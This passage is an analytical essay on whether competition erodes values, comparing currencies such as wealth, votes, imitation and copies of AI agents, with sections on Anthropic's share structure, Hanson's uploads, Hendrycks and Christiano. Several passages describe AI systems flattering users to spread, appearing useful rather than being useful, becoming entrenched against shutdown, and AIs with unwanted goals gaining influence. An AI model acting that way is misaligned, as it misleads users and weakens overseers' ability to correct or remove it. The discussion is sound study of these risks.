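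Kogan and colleagues qualified the result in 2009, in the working paper that also extended the theorem on survival. In that paper's model, people consume all the time, and influence has a stricter test: a trader has a lasting effect only if the trader's beliefs keep distorting the prices of the basic claims, each of which pays out in a single outcome. A trader whose share of consumption is vanishing has no such effect unless γ, the measure of how quickly appetites fade, can rise without limit. For people with logarithmic payoffs, γ stays at 1, so a trader with a vanishing share has no lasting effect among them.

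Suppose a nearly ruined trader's bets reduce everyone else's consumption by 0.1 per cent in some outcome. If γ is 1, the others value another unit in that outcome about 0.1 per cent more, which hardly affects its price. If γ is 100, they value it about 10 per cent more. The effect on prices depends on how much the trader's share of consumption fluctuates, not how large it is. The strict test may also understate influence. Kogan and colleagues note that some long-lived assets could stay mispriced even when the prices of the basic claims have settled. For people with ordinary appetites for risk, influence over most prices eventually follows wealth, but the price of a long-dated asset can reflect the beliefs of a trader who has lost nearly everything for generations after the loss.

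This kind of influence does little for the person who has it. The pessimist doesn't want to make the stock cheap. Price effects can make it harder for mistaken traders to recover their losses. This is another reason to doubt Bradford DeLong's argument that reckless investors survive. DeLong and his co-authors assumed that such investors stop affecting prices once they have little wealth. Influence on prices can even work against a person's values. A household that gives up beef for the sake of cattle makes beef slightly cheaper, so other households eat a little more.

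### Votes and deciding votes

Even where each share of a company carries one vote, influence is not proportional to the number of shares. Suppose three people own 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the shares, and a decision needs more than half of the votes. No owner can decide alone, but any two can together, so all three have equal influence over the decision.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, expresses this as a number. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter's arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. The three owners can join in six orders, and in each of them the second to join takes the total above 50 per cent. Each owner is second in two of the six orders, so each has a power of one third.

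| Vote shares (%) | Votes needed | Power of each holder |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | More than half | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 49, 49, 2 | Two thirds | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 51, 47, 2 | More than half | 1, 0, 0 |
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | More than half | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

A holder of 2 per cent can have as much power as a holder of 49, while a holder of 10 per cent can have none. The index treats every order as equally likely, which is rarely true of real voters. The small owner has no power if the two large owners always agree, but decides every vote if they always disagree.

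Power can also jump while ownership changes smoothly. Suppose one owner's wealth has a selection coefficient of 0.01 a year relative to everyone else's. The owner's share rises from 49 to 51 per cent in eight years, which gives them complete control. Raising it to 99 per cent would take another 455 years at the same advantage and add no power. The growth rate of wealth is therefore a very poor guide to how fast voting power grows, except near a threshold.

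### Anthropic's founders

A company can also separate votes from ownership by design. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, describes a single "Class F" share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. This share belongs to an entity organised by seven co-founders and gives no right to the company's profits. The public's Class A shares carry one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes. On these matters, the founders' share has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1 and the public's shares have an index of 0.

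Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the price of $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly 10 per cent of the company. After the gifts, they would own about 2 per cent and still cast 50.1 per cent of the general votes. Selling more stock to the public would not dilute their share of the votes. Amazon and Google hold stock with the same economic rights as the public's but, with narrow legal exceptions, no votes.

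One limit on the founders' control is that they have to act as a group. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F votes, so each founder has one seventh of the power, however many ordinary shares they own. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, which leaves the outcome to the Class A holders. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, but if one left, the other six could split evenly.

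A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors through its own share, and the founders' share normally decides the remaining seats. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding these powers together as if they were percentages of one vote, since they apply to different decisions. For example, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees, who have votes on a few matters, could together overrule the trust.

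Finally, the founders' control can expire. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' entity for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. This arrangement is a common defence against takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one election. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would keep electing most of the directors.

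These arrangements show that people can keep control of a company after giving away most of their stake in it, but not that influence is generally independent of wealth. The founders could set such terms because investors were eager to buy. The terms have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter: 41 per cent of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

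People without votes can also prevail over those with formal control. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, another AI company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the decision did not last because the company depended on its staff and investors.

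### Ideas that spread by imitation

People can influence what others believe or want without owning anything or having a vote. Wealth still helps, because successful people attract imitators. *Social Contagion and the Survival of Diverse Investment Styles* (Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang, 2023) models this among investors. Each investor has a "philosophy", meaning a tendency to choose one of two investment styles, such as buying cheap stocks or buying stocks that have recently risen. After each period, investors who earned higher returns pass their philosophy on to more people. The model tracks how many investors adopt each philosophy, not how much money they control.

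Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that the philosophies that survive are those that spread well, not necessarily those that enrich their holders. They compare such a philosophy to a virus that spreads at the expense of its hosts. Returns affect how well a philosophy spreads, along with other things, including how people respond to success.

If people pay much more attention to spectacular gains than to modest ones, risky investment styles have an advantage in attracting followers. Suppose, in an invented example, that each investor leads to a number of followers the next year equal to the square of the factor by which the investor's money grew or shrank. A safe style multiplies money by 1.1 every year, so each follower leads to 1.21 followers the year after. A risky style multiplies money by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal odds, and each investor's luck is independent of the others'. Each lucky follower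 leads to 2.56 followers the year after and each unlucky one to 0.36, an average of 1.46. The risky style therefore spreads faster, although most of its followers lose money over two years. A typical follower has one good year and one bad year, which together multiply their money by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96.

In the general version of the model, variable returns help a style spread when the number of imitators rises more than in proportion to returns. If it rises only in proportion, the risky style in the example has no advantage, because both styles have an average return of 1.1. The winning style therefore depends on how people choose whom to imitate. Models in which wealth alone determines success leave this out.

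The model also predicts that different styles will coexist, even when everyone invests in the same market. Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier gamble, that in half of all years each follower of style A leads to 2 followers the next year and each follower of style B leads to 0.4, and that in the other years the figures are reversed. A philosophy of always choosing A shrinks by about 11 per cent a year over the long run, and so does a philosophy of always choosing B. But if the holders of a third philosophy choose by tossing a coin, half of them use each style every year, and their number grows by 20 per cent every year. This philosophy takes over, and both styles survive because its holders keep using both. Mixing the styles limits the philosophy's risk, as dormant seeds do for a plant.

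Hirshleifer and colleagues then add two psychological effects. If people prefer to do what most others do, the population takes longer to settle on the philosophy that eventually wins. If people pay more attention to unusual philosophies, diversity increases, and a philosophy's popularity may rise and fall in cycles that cause price bubbles. The main results also hold when a popular philosophy pushes up the prices of the stocks its followers buy.

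The model is limited as evidence about values because its investors use no information about the market, and because an investment style is a means to wealth, not something people want for its own sake. Most people would drop a style, but not a religion, if they became convinced that it lost money. Still, the model shows that even in finance, where success is easiest to measure in money, the number of people who hold an idea and their wealth can move in opposite directions.

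### Can influence be a currency?

The argument that competition erodes values depends on a quantity that people can accumulate, that helps them gain more of it, and that passes to others who share their values. Offspring and resources meet these conditions at least roughly, but influence in general may not meet any of them.

Influence is specific to a domain. The newcomer who halves the price of a stock has no more say in an election than anyone else, and Anthropic's trustees can elect directors but cannot set the company's product prices. A claim that generous people are gaining influence means little until someone specifies what they influence.

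Influence also has no fixed total. Suppose three siblings inherit a house. If a sale needs only the eldest's consent, one person can block it. If it needs the consent of all three, three people can block it, and the eldest has as much power to do so as before. Likewise, two friends who change each other's minds both gain influence without taking any from a third person. The Shapley–Shubik index always adds up to 1, but only because it counts deciding votes under a single rule. The erosion argument's conclusion is about shares, and a person's influence cannot be a share of anything without a total.

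The third difficulty is that influence may not pass to heirs as wealth does. A persuasive speaker's children may not be persuasive, and followers may reinterpret the message after the speaker dies. The pessimist's heirs receive what remains of the money, but may not share the pessimism that made it move prices. The founders' control through the Class F share ends when too few of them remain. Institutions can preserve influence for longer. The trust's share passes from one group of trustees to the next without a time limit, but later trustees may want different things from the people who created the trust.

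These objections apply to some measures of influence more than others. Adopters of an idea can recruit more adopters, so their number can compound, and it can be expressed as a share of the population. Votes can also be expressed as a share of a total, and a party can use a majority to entrench itself. But adopters and votes are each narrower than influence and have their own selection coefficients, and we can infer little about one from a high score in the other.

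Even if influence is not a currency and cannot accumulate across generations, it may decide the rules under which offspring and resources do. Laws determine who can inherit, how heavily fortunes are taxed, how many children a family can afford and whether anyone may own a particular kind of machine. A small change in such rules can reverse the direction of selection.

The two accurate traders described earlier have discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, so their survival indices differ by about 0.0104 a year. Suppose a parliament introduces a yearly tax of 2 per cent on large fortunes, and only the patient trader has one. If neither trader changes their behaviour, the tax lowers the growth rate of the patient trader's fortune by about 0.0202 a year. The selection coefficient becomes −0.0098, and the ratio of the patient trader's fortune to the other's halves in about 70 years. In practice the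 tax would stop once the fortune fell below the threshold for a large one, so it would hold the patient trader near that threshold instead of ruining them.

If the parties in that parliament have 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the seats, and the two large ones disagree about the tax, the small party decides the outcome. Its members may have no children and no savings, but their votes would determine whether patience keeps its advantage in wealth. Counting their descendants or their money would not measure this influence.

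The power to set rules matters in the long run only if the rules last. A later parliament could repeal the tax, and the patient trader has the motive and money to campaign for repeal. If the law is easy to change, the wealthy may regain their influence within a few elections. But if the law also restricts who can change it, a group that holds the deciding vote only once could shape the competition for centuries after losing its seats. Whether votes would settle such questions among people with obedient AI systems is a separate matter.

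## What changes when agents can be copied?

A company can start a thousand AI agents in minutes if it can pay for the computing power, whereas a political party that wants more voters has to persuade people or wait for children to grow up. The number of copies may be a misleading measure of an AI system's success, even if such fast copying makes it look like the natural one. That number depends on what we count as a copy, and someone other than the copied system may benefit when copies multiply.

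### What counts as a copy?

The simplest measure is the number of running instances. Suppose two owners each control 1,000 units of compute, or processing power. The first runs 100 small agents using 10 units each, and the second runs 10 large agents using 100 each. The first owner has ten times as many copies but the same amount of compute. If one large agent does as much work as ten small ones, the extra copies give the first owner no advantage.

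We could instead weight each instance by the compute it uses. The two owners are then equal, because 100 × 10 = 10 × 100. This measure also accounts for speed. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that emulated human minds would typically run about 1,000 times as fast as ours, and pointed out that faster minds need more processors. An instance count gives such a mind the same weight as one running at human speed. The drawback of weighting by compute is that the number of copies becomes a measure of resources.

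Another option is to count derived models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived if its developers took another model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with another model's. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. This count doesn't measure how many instances are running, since a derived model is a file that may have none, and a model that nobody has modified may have millions.

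Running an instance of an agent costs money. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the same experiment with 12 agents on each of three language models. One run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The price of one Claude run would have paid for 113 Gemini runs.

An owner with compute C, whose agents each need k, can run N = C/k of them, so the growth rate of N is the growth rate of C minus that of k. An owner who halves k three times can run eight times as many copies on the same compute. But k can't shrink forever, because an agent that is too small can't do its job. Once each owner's k stops changing, their copies grow at the same rate as their compute, and the selection coefficient between two owners is the same whether it is measured in copies or compute.

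### Obedient copies

Suppose a charity runs 1,000 copies of a model, an arms dealer runs 9,000 copies of the same model, and every copy faithfully does what its owner wants. If the dealer starts another 9,000, the model has nearly twice as many copies, but only the dealer's aims benefit, and the charity's share of the agents falls from 10 per cent to about 5. Like the hired guards in Carlsmith's example, an obedient copy serves its owner's aims, so making more copies is a means to the owner's success. The owners' resources and influence are therefore a better guide to who is winning than the number of copies.

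Copies become a currency of their own only if their dispositions affect how often they multiply, or if they can own property or vote.

Dispositions can affect which agents spread, even when nobody intends it. In an invented example, two versions of an assistant are equally good at their work, but one flatters its users. Each month, 96 per cent of the flatterer's customers renew, compared with 95 per cent for the candid version, and each version attracts new customers in proportion to those it already has. The selection coefficient is about 0.13 a year in the flatterer's favour, so the ratio of its customers to the candid version's doubles in about five and a half years. This can happen even if both versions obey every instruction, because few users think to give one about flattery.

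*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. The spread of flattery has elements of both, since customers decide what to renew without deciding what to breed. According to a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the researchers want the "reproduction" of AI systems to stay under complete and centralised human control. Such control would stop agents from deciding how many copies to make, but would not determine whose aims the copies served.

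An agent that kept its own earnings would itself be a principal. If agents could vote, the owner of 100 small agents would control ten times as many votes as the owner of 10 large ones, and both would have reason to divide their compute among the smallest agents that qualified to vote. Owners could turn compute into influence this way if their agents voted as instructed, but if the agents voted as they liked, the influence of their own values would grow with their numbers.

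### Hanson's uploads

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson describes copies that do own property. He supposes that uploads, the scanned minds described earlier, arrive before anyone can program human-level intelligence. They earn wages and borrow money, and the main limits on their numbers are money and politics.

An upload who works as a contract lawyer considers an offer to pay for a copy of herself. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. She keeps agreeing while wages stay above that minimum, and the growing supply of lawyers pushes wages down. Suppose lawyers earn 100 a day, most would refuse to work for less than 60, and this upload would accept 20. Her copies would multiply until the wage was close to 20, by which time most other lawyers would have left the profession.

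At this stage Hanson measures success by the number of copies. The values that become common are those of capable people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard. The wealth may go to other people, since Hanson argues that those who never copy themselves could grow richer even as their wages fell, if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads.

Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever earns a lineage the highest long-term financial return, because money can buy more copies. Uploads who "go wild in copying" would become more numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population.

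For example, suppose two lineages each start with wealth of 100. The eager one buys 100 untrained copies and grows by 5 per cent a year. The careful one buys 50 copies, spends the rest on training them and grows by 10 per cent a year. The careful lineage is richer after one year and has as many copies as the eager one after about 15. After 50 years it has five times as many copies and ten times the wealth. In Hanson's long run, then, competition selects for resources, and the number of copies follows from them.

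This holds only while people are free to buy copies. Hanson expects pressure to ban uploads and suggests instead taxing them and giving the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He notes that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* develops the scenario in detail and calls an emulated mind an "em". Ems earn near-subsistence wages, and most are copies that last only for a short task, so the number of copies depends on when you count them. A clan that runs 1,000 extra copies for one hour a day has more than 1,000 members during that hour and very few for the rest of the day. Those extra copies use as much compute as about 42 copies running all day.

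Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. Each of the resulting clans could have billions or even trillions of members, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. If success is measured by number of copies, almost everyone alive would have lost to a few hundred people. Yet Hanson expects ordinary humans to live comfortably on the margins of em society, so people who lose very badly by that measure could still be fairly well off.

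The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why most ems wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics content to serve their employers. If Caplan is right, ems would be close to obedient copies, and billions of them would mostly advance their employers' aims. The 1994 essay partly supports this view, since it predicts that investors will look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values.

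AI has advanced much further than brain scanning, so events have not followed Hanson's order. He expected many of the consequences of uploading to no longer apply once human-level AI arrived. The essay compares having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself. Such AIs would keep no wages and have no say in whether they were copied, so the lawyer's reasoning doesn't apply to them.

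### Hendrycks on the fitness of AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) applies the erosion argument to AI systems. He argues that they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. He defines an AI's fitness as how much it propagates. On this definition, competition selects for copies, and one company's imitation of another's design counts as a copy.

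Hendrycks concludes, however, that the "most influential" future agents will probably be selfish. Influence is different from propagation. One system that sets a central bank's interest rates has more influence than a million that operate shop tills. Hendrycks also treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. If a company replaces its clerks with obedient agents, the clerks lose their jobs and the agents multiply, but the profits go to the company's owners.

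The shift from copies to influence is clearer in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, which describes selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that humans find harder to understand. That AI might soon be obsolete, with no running copies. It would then have very low fitness by Hendrycks's definition, unless its successors inherited something from it.

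Hendrycks writes that an AI could "multiply itself perfectly without limit", but compute limits how many copies can run at once. He also expects AIs to evolve quickly because millions of their generations could fit into a human lifetime. More generations speed up selection only if some versions do better than others in each generation.

The argument is more convincing where a disposition helps an AI spread even if its owner doesn't want it to. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so built into daily operations that switching it off would be very disruptive. An owner who wants to remove both will probably remove only the first, which leaves the entrenched AI available to copy even though nobody chose entrenchment as a goal.

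Hendrycks also predicts that AIs able to edit their own code would come to value fitness itself, much as Hanson expects people to value descendants as such, and that competition would eliminate every other value. This prediction requires AIs to control both their goals and their copying, which obedient agents do not. It could also fail if agents checked their goals against a stored original, which a later section considers. However, Hendrycks suggests that an owner's control might weaken if an AI passes parts of its task to other AIs that have goals of their own, such as self-preservation, because these goals may distort the original one.

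*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the link between selection and selfishness. Animals evolved a drive for dominance because they competed with each other for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks's partial answer is that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they expect to hear. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well users can tell real usefulness from its appearance. This is easy for a program that either runs or crashes, but much harder for medical or financial advice.

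### Which traits spread among open models?

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, using the information that developers post with each model. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own.

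Which model was most successful depended on how success was measured. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, had the most children (models derived from it), but the most downloaded model was one that detects explicit images.

The researchers compared models by the text of these descriptions. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, as in a biological family. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would differ from the parent in its own way. Developers evidently tend to make the same kinds of changes.

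Most of these changes have a clear direction. Large base models often support many languages, but models derived from them tend to support only a few, usually including English. A derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Licences change in 15 per cent of the 320,065 recorded inheritances, usually from commercial or restrictive terms towards permissive ones.

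The finding on licences is the most relevant to obedience, because a licence sets out what the original owner wants others to do with the model. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly and still ignore those wishes. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, but when descendants of Gemma models carry a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. If every step had a 15 per cent chance of changing the licence, and no licence ever changed back, only 44 per cent of lineages would still have the original after five steps.

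These results show which way traits change between parent and child models, not whether permissive licences or short documentation help a model reproduce. A trait can become common because developers keep adding it, even if models with it have fewer descendants than others. To detect selection, we would have to check whether models with the trait have more or fewer children than otherwise similar models without it. The records also leave out family links that nobody logged, and they cover licences, languages and tasks rather than behaviour, so we can't use them to learn whether honest models have more descendants than deceptive ones.

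### Experiments that select agents

Experiments can separate selection from other causes of change, but the experimenters have to decide what counts as success. Vallinder and Hughes measured success by resources. Their 12 agents each start with 10 units and play 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, a donor decides how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. The donor sees what the partner recently gave to someone else, and the same two agents never meet twice. After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continues for ten generations.

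If everyone always gave everything, agents would finish with 30,720 units on average. But a donor does best in any one round by giving nothing, so generosity lasts only if donors give less to agents who have been mean to others. Average holdings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Cooperation failed to build up in two of Claude's five runs, where the first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent of their units, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. The same currency thus led to generosity or meanness depending on the model and on small differences at the start.

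The agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they may have chosen their strategies with selection in mind. The experiment also lacked a comparison group without selection, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Part of the rise in generosity may therefore come from how Claude rewrites strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the earlier example. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. In a simulated population of 12 agents, those with higher payoffs were more likely to multiply, until only one attitude remained. When the population started with four agents of each kind, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of the twelve combinations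 of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two.

Cooperation lost this advantage when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of coming out wrong. Aggression then took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. With that starting mix, aggression would have taken over in 67 per cent of runs if attitude had made no difference. Under those conditions, selection between the attitudes was often weak compared with chance.

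*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rule closer to how people choose software. Each agent may adopt the model and attitude of a randomly chosen peer, with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that research on this larger scale found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. He does not say whether population size or the copying rule explains the difference from his own results.

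*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison group missing from the donor game. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with differently worded instructions, solve an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every answer earns 100 units. One market fines agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while another charges 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they write. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The comparison group has no money, and the experimenters replace two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

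| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No payments | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The agents knew nothing about the payments and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these results. In the market that charged per token, accuracy collapsed even though agents were not charged for being accurate. Claude does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" saved money but made its answers much less accurate.

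Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the group without payments. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or rewording may tend to produce instructions to be more careful. Both markets still ended with accuracy significantly different from this group's, so selection had an effect in each.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20 running instances in every round of every market, so counting instances would have shown no change and missed an almost complete takeover at the level of instructions. In eight of the ten runs that charged per token, all the final agents had inherited their instructions from a single founder.

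A real owner would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten, but would be less likely to notice a fault that customers like. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two studies of training for approval. El and Zou (2025) trained agents to compete for an audience's approval and found that the agents' harmful behaviour increased. Sharma and others found that optimising a model for human approval made it more flattering and less accurate. Neither study involved copying successful agents, but a company that kept and copied the agents its customers rated highest would apply much the same pressure.

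## Can a value be costly in one currency and neutral in another?

A couple who decide not to have children fall behind in offspring within a generation, but they can invest the money they would have spent on a family. Someone who gives away a tenth of a fortune owns a smaller share of all wealth, but may have gained allies and imitators. Each choice lowers a person's standing in one currency and may raise it in another. The Swedish family records show the first pattern. People whose parents had few children earned more but left slightly fewer descendants.

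A value can reduce its holder's success in one currency and have no effect in another. In the complete markets described earlier, a love of opera has no long-run effect on a trader's share of wealth, but a trader who spends every evening at the opera may never start a family. Calling a value neutral therefore requires specifying the currency, and a value that is neutral in wealth can still disappear if its survival depends on births.

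### A test for hidden costs

A loss in some other currency matters if it leads to a loss in the governing one. The full cost of a value is therefore

full cost = d + k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + …

where d is the direct cost in the governing currency, each L is a loss in another currency, and each k is a conversion rate, the amount of the governing currency that disappears with each unit lost.

Suppose competition selects for resources, and refusing to flatter powerful people requires no spending but reduces a person's influence by 20 per cent. If each per cent of influence adds 0.05 percentage points to the person's yearly return on wealth, perhaps through better contracts, the refusal lowers that return by 20 × 0.05 = 1 percentage point. The selection coefficient is then −0.01, so the person's wealth relative to a flatterer's halves every 69 years.

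The hidden cost can also be self-reinforcing. If influence falls in proportion to wealth, by the time the person's relative wealth is down by a fifth, their influence is down by 36 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and the hidden cost has risen to 1.8 points a year.

Gains in other currencies reduce the full cost. Someone who gives away 2 per cent of their wealth every year has a direct cost of 2 points. If the gifts raise their influence by 30 per cent, then at the same conversion rate of 0.05 they get back 1.5 points, and the full cost is half a point. At a rate of 0.07 they would get back 2.1 points, a net gain of 0.1. Whether the same generosity leaves someone poorer or richer can therefore depend on how much wealth influence brings in their society.

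A recurring cost is much worse than a one-time cost. A single gift of a fifth of a fortune lowers the donor's relative wealth by a fifth, but it falls no further if the donor then earns and saves like everyone else. A cost of 1 point a year lowers relative wealth by the same amount in 22 years and keeps lowering it after that.

The test's weak point is that nobody has measured most of these conversion rates, and they change. On a farm without machines, children soon produce more than they eat, so offspring convert into resources. In a rich country, children cost their parents money for twenty years, and where machines do all the work, extra workers may add nothing to output.

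### How small is too small to matter?

A value that fails the test may still be effectively neutral, because chance can outweigh a small disadvantage. In a population that stays at 1,000, where people pass on their values to their successors, a new value held by one person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over if it makes no difference to success, the same as anyone else's. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how this chance changes under selection. With a selection coefficient of −0.0001 per generation, it is about 1 in 1,100, hardly worse. With −0.01, it is about 4 in 100 billion. Chance outweighs the disadvantage when the coefficient is smaller in size than roughly one over the population size, here 0.001.

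The threshold below which a disadvantage is effectively neutral depends on the number of independent competitors. If 200 principals controlled nearly all the world's compute, the threshold among them would be about 0.005 per generation of successors, even if billions of other people were alive. Concentrating power therefore makes selection weaker relative to chance.

For wealth, as with the two traders earlier, the threshold depends on how much fortunes fluctuate. If σ is the typical yearly effect of luck on the logarithm of relative wealth, luck adds up to about σ√t over t years, while a steady yearly disadvantage of s adds up to st. The two are equal after (σ/s)² years. With σ at 0.2 and s at 0.01, the hidden cost of refusing to flatter would take (0.2/0.01)² = 400 years to become as large as the typical effect of luck.

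Even without luck, a small disadvantage may have too little time to make much difference. The odds change by a factor of e^(st), which is close to 1 when st is close to 0. If each per cent of influence brought only 0.0005 points of return, refusing to flatter would have an s of −0.0001. An even split would then become about 49 to 51 after 500 years, but the odds would be about 22,000 to 1 against after 100,000 years. Anyone who claims that a value is effectively neutral for lack of time therefore has to give an end date.

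### Why patient people might all behave alike

Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that competition should leave most values intact once agents plan far enough ahead. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they want the future to contain. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people would expand before making people happy, because otherwise a rival who wants a universe full of copies of himself could take all the territory. The rival would expand first too. If they expand equally well, the selection coefficient between their values is zero.

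History has not worked this way, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including humans, rarely reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them short-sighted drives that happen to lead to expansion. Reproduction also copies values badly. Children's values differ from their parents', and a charitable foundation can grow only by hiring people, whose values slowly pull it back towards those of the general population. Machines that planned over long periods and passed on their goals intact would remove both obstacles.

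Christiano expects selection to keep favouring patience, and not only among investors. People who care about the future may have more children to shape it. Politicians who care about how government will look in 100 years will use their power to shape it rather than to win today's fights. Christiano predicts that in a thousand years, the most influential preferences will be those of people who care now about what happens then.

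Patience appears to help in all three currencies in these examples. But a patient household cannot spend the same money on shares, eight children and a political campaign. If it picks a currency that competition turns out not to select for, a less patient household that picked the right one may overtake it. Under Christiano's argument, values are therefore neutral only among people who can tell which currency competition selects for, or who can convert their gains into it once they find out.

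Patience also does not guarantee kindness, since a patient tyrant would do as well as a patient philanthropist. Christiano is optimistic because people's long-term wishes seem to him to be close to their stated moral views. He expects a compromise among those wishes to be perhaps 10 times worse, by his own standards, than his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

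### Copying a competitor's strategy

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to AI systems with goals that nobody wanted them to have. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that its owners can decide how to use later. Under this assumption, if humans start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and the unwanted AIs with 1 per cent, humans should expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

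The reasoning comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which considers games where the players' shares always add up to 1 and the rules treat every player alike. Suppose three of four players form a coalition against the fourth. Each of the three can independently copy the fourth's strategy, including any randomization. Because the rules are symmetric, all four then expect equal shares, so the coalition expects three quarters of the total. More generally, a coalition with a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the total in expectation.

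Minorities have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, players choose a number, and only those who choose the most popular one get anything. A majority can secretly agree on a random number from 1 to 100, which leaves an outsider with a 1 per cent chance of matching it. The guarantee for majorities also doesn't rise smoothly with their size. A commenter showed that a coalition just short of two thirds of the players may be unable to secure more than half of the total.

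The proof requires the majority to know what the minority is doing. Taylor also notes that real strategies depend on circumstances, such as an agent's location, and that it is unclear how to copy a strategy into a different setting. Most importantly, the proof requires the shares to add up to a fixed total. Influence in general has no fixed total, so the argument works best for resources such as distant stars, which nobody can yet increase or destroy.

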